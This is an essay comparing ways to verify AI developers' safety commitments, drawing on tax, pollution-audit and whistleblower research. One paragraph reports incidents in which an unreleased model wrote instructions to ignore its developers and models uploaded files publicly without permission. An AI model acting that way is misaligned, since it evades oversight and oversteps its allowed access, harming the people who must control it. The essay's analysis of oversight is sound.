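Theft warnings at Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park had a similar problem. Visitors were pocketing pieces of fossilised wood, and the park's signs told them that it was losing 14 tons a year this way. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, suspected that such warnings made stealing seem normal. On weekends over five weeks, they laid out marked pieces of wood along three paths, put one of four signs at the start of each path, and counted the missing pieces two hours later. The table gives the percentages they reported and the number of pieces these imply.

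| Message on the sign | Pieces laid out | Pieces stolen | Share stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | 300 | 5 | 1.67% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 300 | 16 | 5.33% |
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 240 | 19 | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 300 | 15 | 5.00% |

Visitors stole least when the sign plainly told them not to (an injunctive norm) and most when it said many others had stolen (a descriptive norm).

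The first result is more solid than the second. The paper doesn't compare these signs with having no sign, though popular accounts often do, so it can't show that any sign increased theft. The difference between "many have stolen" and "most have not" was too small to rule out chance. Although 2,655 visitors took part, the results depend on only 55 stolen pieces, and one family could have taken several of them.

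Park officials kept their old signs anyway, because visitors had told rangers they would be less likely to steal if they heard about the thefts. AI executives might give equally unreliable answers about how a rival's breach would affect them.

Cialdini and colleagues advise communicators to present bad conduct as rare and widely disapproved of. Compare two reports on the same breach:

- "AI companies keep breaking their safety promises, and Larkspur is the latest."
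- "Larkspur released a model on 3 March without the outside test it had promised. The other five signatories all ran theirs. Larkspur has now withdrawn the model until testers have finished."

The second report identifies the rule, how many other companies kept it and what happened to the one that broke it. It would be better for compliance, but only if it were true. If four of the six companies had skipped the test, a reporter couldn't honestly call the breach rare and would have to rely on describing the disapproval and the consequences. Someone would also have to record which companies kept the rule.

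### What publicity did to taxpayers and companies

Norwegians have long been able to look up one another's income and tax. Until 2001 this usually meant consulting a printed book at a local office, but that year national newspapers put the records online. The change made less difference in municipalities where people could already buy printed catalogues of local tax records. *Taxes on the Internet* (Bø, Slemrod and Thoresen, 2015) compared municipalities with and without these catalogues and found that business owners' reported income rose about 3% more in those without them.

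The Norwegian records covered everyone, whether or not they had cheated, so a neighbour could notice that the owner of a large house had reported a tiny income without getting the impression that most people cheat. The AI equivalent would be a public table of what every developer did before every release, including developers that kept all their commitments.

Disclosure seems to have worked less well in Japan, which until the mid-2000s published only taxable incomes above 40 million yen (about $400,000). According to the earlier working paper by Slemrod, Thoresen and Bø (2013), also called *Taxes on the Internet*, some companies reported income just below the threshold to stay off the list, and disclosure didn't lead businesses in general to report more income. If AI developers had to publish safety results only for major releases, they would have a similar reason to call more releases minor.

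Perez-Truglia and Troiano (2018) tested shaming more directly in *Shaming Tax Delinquents*. They sent letters to 34,334 people who owed tax in three American states, and varied how much the letters emphasised that others could see the debt. Greater emphasis made people who owed less than $2,500 more likely to pay, but had no detectable effect on those who owed more. Reminders of financial penalties increased payment in both groups. This suggests that embarrassment alone won't deter a company that could gain tens of millions of dollars from an early launch.

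Some of the letters also told people about their neighbours' unpaid taxes, and this information had no effect on payment. That is mildly reassuring about the risk that publicising breaches makes them seem normal. But everyone in the experiment already owed taxes, so it can't show whether hearing about other people's debts would lead someone who had always paid to stop.

The study closest to AI concerns large British companies. The law required them to list all their subsidiaries, including those in tax havens, but the charity ActionAid found that many of the hundred largest companies on the London stock exchange weren't doing so and publicly pressed them to comply. In *Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior*, Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde (2016) found that the companies under pressure disclosed more subsidiaries, used tax havens less and avoided less tax than the others in the hundred.

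The Midas Project does something similar when it compares a system card with a safety framework. But ActionAid could cite a clear legal requirement, which made it harder for companies to dispute the charge. The companies that had left subsidiaries off their lists may also have differed from the rest in other ways that affected their later taxes.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Publicity works only if the published information is true. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports. Yet plants could often buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

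Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
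3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant as meeting the pollution standard. Many of these were just below the limit, perhaps because such a reading attracts less attention than a very low one. The new system made these false readings 80% less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people.

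The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical variation in the readings), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. These plants had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

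In an AI version, large developers could pay into a common fund, an independent body could assign an auditor at random to each major release, and a second auditor could repeat a fifth of the tests on a saved copy of the model. The second auditor could check whether the first had correctly measured how often attackers got past the safeguards. A judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk would be much harder to check, because two honest auditors could disagree. There may also be too few qualified auditors to make random assignment meaningful, and many of them will have worked for one of the developers.

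The Gujarat regulator could close plants, which gave accurate reports consequences that the White House accord's audits lack.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic

Besides the outside reviews of some Risk Reports, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for an outside party to check about once a year whether the company has followed the policy's procedures. This check could catch a skipped step or a late report, but not necessarily a poor decision made by following the procedures, a weakness it shares with certification in the chemical industry.

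Anthropic picks the reviewers in both cases, as the plants did in Gujarat's old system. A reviewer chosen this way can still be critical. In November 2026, METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated how much the company's AI progress had accelerated. METR has said in the past that it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes one motive for leniency. But it still depends on developers for access to their models and data, and a developer that disliked its conclusions could choose another reviewer next time.

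METR could publish its conclusions but not all of its evidence. In its separate assessment of the acceleration that month, it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but the redactions force rivals to trust METR's judgement instead of checking the evidence themselves. A second reviewer with the same access could confirm or dispute the conclusion without revealing secrets.

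Some proposals would place outside evaluators inside the companies. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify that they keep their commitments. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to accept such evaluators. An evaluator inside Larkspur could notice a skipped test before the launch, whereas an annual reviewer might find out months later.

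However, people who work closely with a company can adopt its standards, as the emissions inspectors did when they changed garages. Rotating evaluators between developers might help, although developers would worry about evaluators carrying what they learned at one company to its rivals.

Miranda Bogen of the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behavior. Companies must also have a duty to fix what the testers find, and someone has to tell the relevant outsiders when a model fails.

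### OpenAI's deadlines for reporting incidents

In September 2026, OpenAI promised to publish rules for reporting when its models misbehave. It had just confirmed its role in an incident involving a German wiki filled by AI agents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks earlier and said nothing.

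OpenAI published the rules on 16 September, along with reports on six other incidents (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). In one, an unreleased model wrote, in its own working summaries, instructions to ignore messages from its developers. In others, models uploaded files to public websites without permission.

Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that, under OpenAI's new rules, any employee can flag a suspected incident for the safety teams to review. OpenAI promises to disclose an incident within six business days if it is ready to publish, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, will take longer. Employees who think their managers have wrongly decided against disclosure can appeal to senior leaders.

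Six business days is fast compared with the months it took for OpenAI's missing risk tiers to make the news. But OpenAI pays for and runs the whole process, decides how much investigation a case needs, and publishes the result. The most serious incidents may also be the slowest to come out, because attacks on other companies, like the one on Hugging Face, involve a third party.

These deadlines apply to misbehavior by models, not by the company. If OpenAI skipped a promised test, the rules wouldn't clearly require a report. Incident reports can still help reveal a breach, for example by showing that a model was more dangerous than its safety rating suggested.

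California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web notes that the wiki incident didn't fit neatly into either category. These reports go to officials, not the public. From 2027, California will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. Such a summary could show developers that incidents are common without embarrassing anyone or revealing what happened afterwards, much like the sign about past visitors taking wood.

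Calvin's worry about candid companies applies here too, since a rival that publishes no incidents may look safer than OpenAI, which published six. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its approach would inform shared standards and regulations. A shared standard would make incident counts easier to compare, provided someone checked for unreported incidents.

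### Scorecards, change logs and whistleblowers

Developers don't choose who writes an independent scorecard or control what it contains. However, the universities and non-profits that produce scorecards mostly see only what companies have disclosed. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index comparing AI developers, gives OpenAI zero for an item on the main sources of user data in its training because OpenAI disclosed nothing about them. Such a score puts pressure on a company to publish more.

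How a scorecard presents its results may also matter. In a field experiment in California, households that learned they used less electricity than their neighbours began to use more, unless the message also included a sign of approval. A developer that learns it scores well above the industry average might similarly conclude that it is doing more than it has to. A scorecard could avoid this by reporting which companies kept each promise and measuring them against that promise instead of the industry average.

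Change logs record edits to companies' policies. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026), for example, logged that OpenAI had removed three sentences about safety testing and real-world feedback from a web page in May, and rated the change as minor. Anyone can keep such a log cheaply and publish it without the developer's permission. It makes revisions much harder to hide, but it doesn't show when a company ignores rules it hasn't changed. A long list of trivial edits could also make it seem that every company is constantly weakening its rules.

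Employees can report breaches that no public document reveals. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* counts violations of AI safety policies as misconduct that staff can report. It also counts unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct, although OpenAI (2026) says the policy protects employees' right to make legally protected disclosures. When staff report only internally, the company controls the investigation and what the public learns, but SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report violations to the attorney general.

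In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed more of them than either auditors or the SEC did. But no one can count on an employee to come forward, so a lack of reports gives Dunmore little assurance that Larkspur is keeping its promises.

### The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

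A shared organisation could set common rules for audits and incident reports. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

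Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokerage firms (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The plans cover outside testing before release, incident reporting rules and auditor accreditation. The body would also clarify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's story.

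Giving someone the authority to decide what a developer's safety framework means could be especially useful for limiting the spread of rule-breaking. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex dragged on partly because nobody had that authority. With a ruling, rivals would have known whether OpenAI's narrow reading of its framework was acceptable before they adopted similar readings.

But the plan omits much of what makes FINRA effective. Most American brokerage firms have to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the industry, and the SEC oversees it. FINRA also runs a public database where anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary record. Stan reports that the companies hadn't set out any enforcement powers for the AI body. Without such powers, the body could end up like the early Responsible Care.

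Limited membership is another weakness. 李 reports that the body's first round of evaluations would probably exclude Meta and many developers of open models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The body could therefore do little to assure Google that Meta was keeping its promises. Some people in the industry also worry that the founders could use the standards to keep out competitors.

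The three companies would presumably pay for the body, and their working group has been discussing who should run it. Possible scientific advisers include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, according to 李, although the companies hadn't yet approached everyone on their list. Paying for the body needn't corrupt its audits, since large developers could fund them without choosing the auditors. The three companies would have to give up the power to replace an auditor who criticised them, and the reported plans don't commit them to that.

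Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese developers test one another's models before release, which resembles INPO's inspections of nuclear plants. A rival would have a stronger motive to find faults than an auditor hoping to be hired again. But the rival would also have a motive to exaggerate them or learn its competitor's secrets, and two developers could agree to be lenient with each other.

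### Ranking the designs

The table ranks the designs by how well they would expose a breach, show what happened afterwards and assure rivals that others were complying.

| Rank | Design | Exposes a breach | Shows the response | Reassures rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomly assigned auditors with central pay and repeat checks | Well | Well, if follow-up is public | Well, if all leading developers take part |
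| 2 | Published reviews by outsiders whom the developer picks | Fairly well | Partly | Partly |
| 3 | Whistleblower channels to an outside authority | Well, but unpredictably | Only if the authority publishes | Poorly |
| 4 | Incident reports with deadlines | Only indirectly | Fairly well | Partly |
| 5 | Scorecards | Only from public evidence | In later editions | Partly |
| 6 | Change logs | Revisions only | Poorly | Slightly |

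The standards body could belong anywhere from first to near the bottom, depending on whether it assigns auditors and publishes what they find.

The first-place ranking is based mainly on the Gujarat trial, which is good evidence but comes from a very different industry. The research on fraud supports ranking whistleblowers high, and the British study of subsidiaries suggests that scorecards could deserve a higher rank when they test companies against a clear rule. The rest of the order is based on reasoning. So is the whole column on reassuring rivals, because none of these studies measured whether a company complied more after seeing its competitors pass an audit.

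A standards body could collect some of that evidence itself. It could assign auditors at random to half of the major releases, let developers choose their own auditors for the other half, and have a second team repeat some of the tests in both groups. With only dozens of releases a year, a small or moderate difference would take time to detect, but the difference in Gujarat was large.
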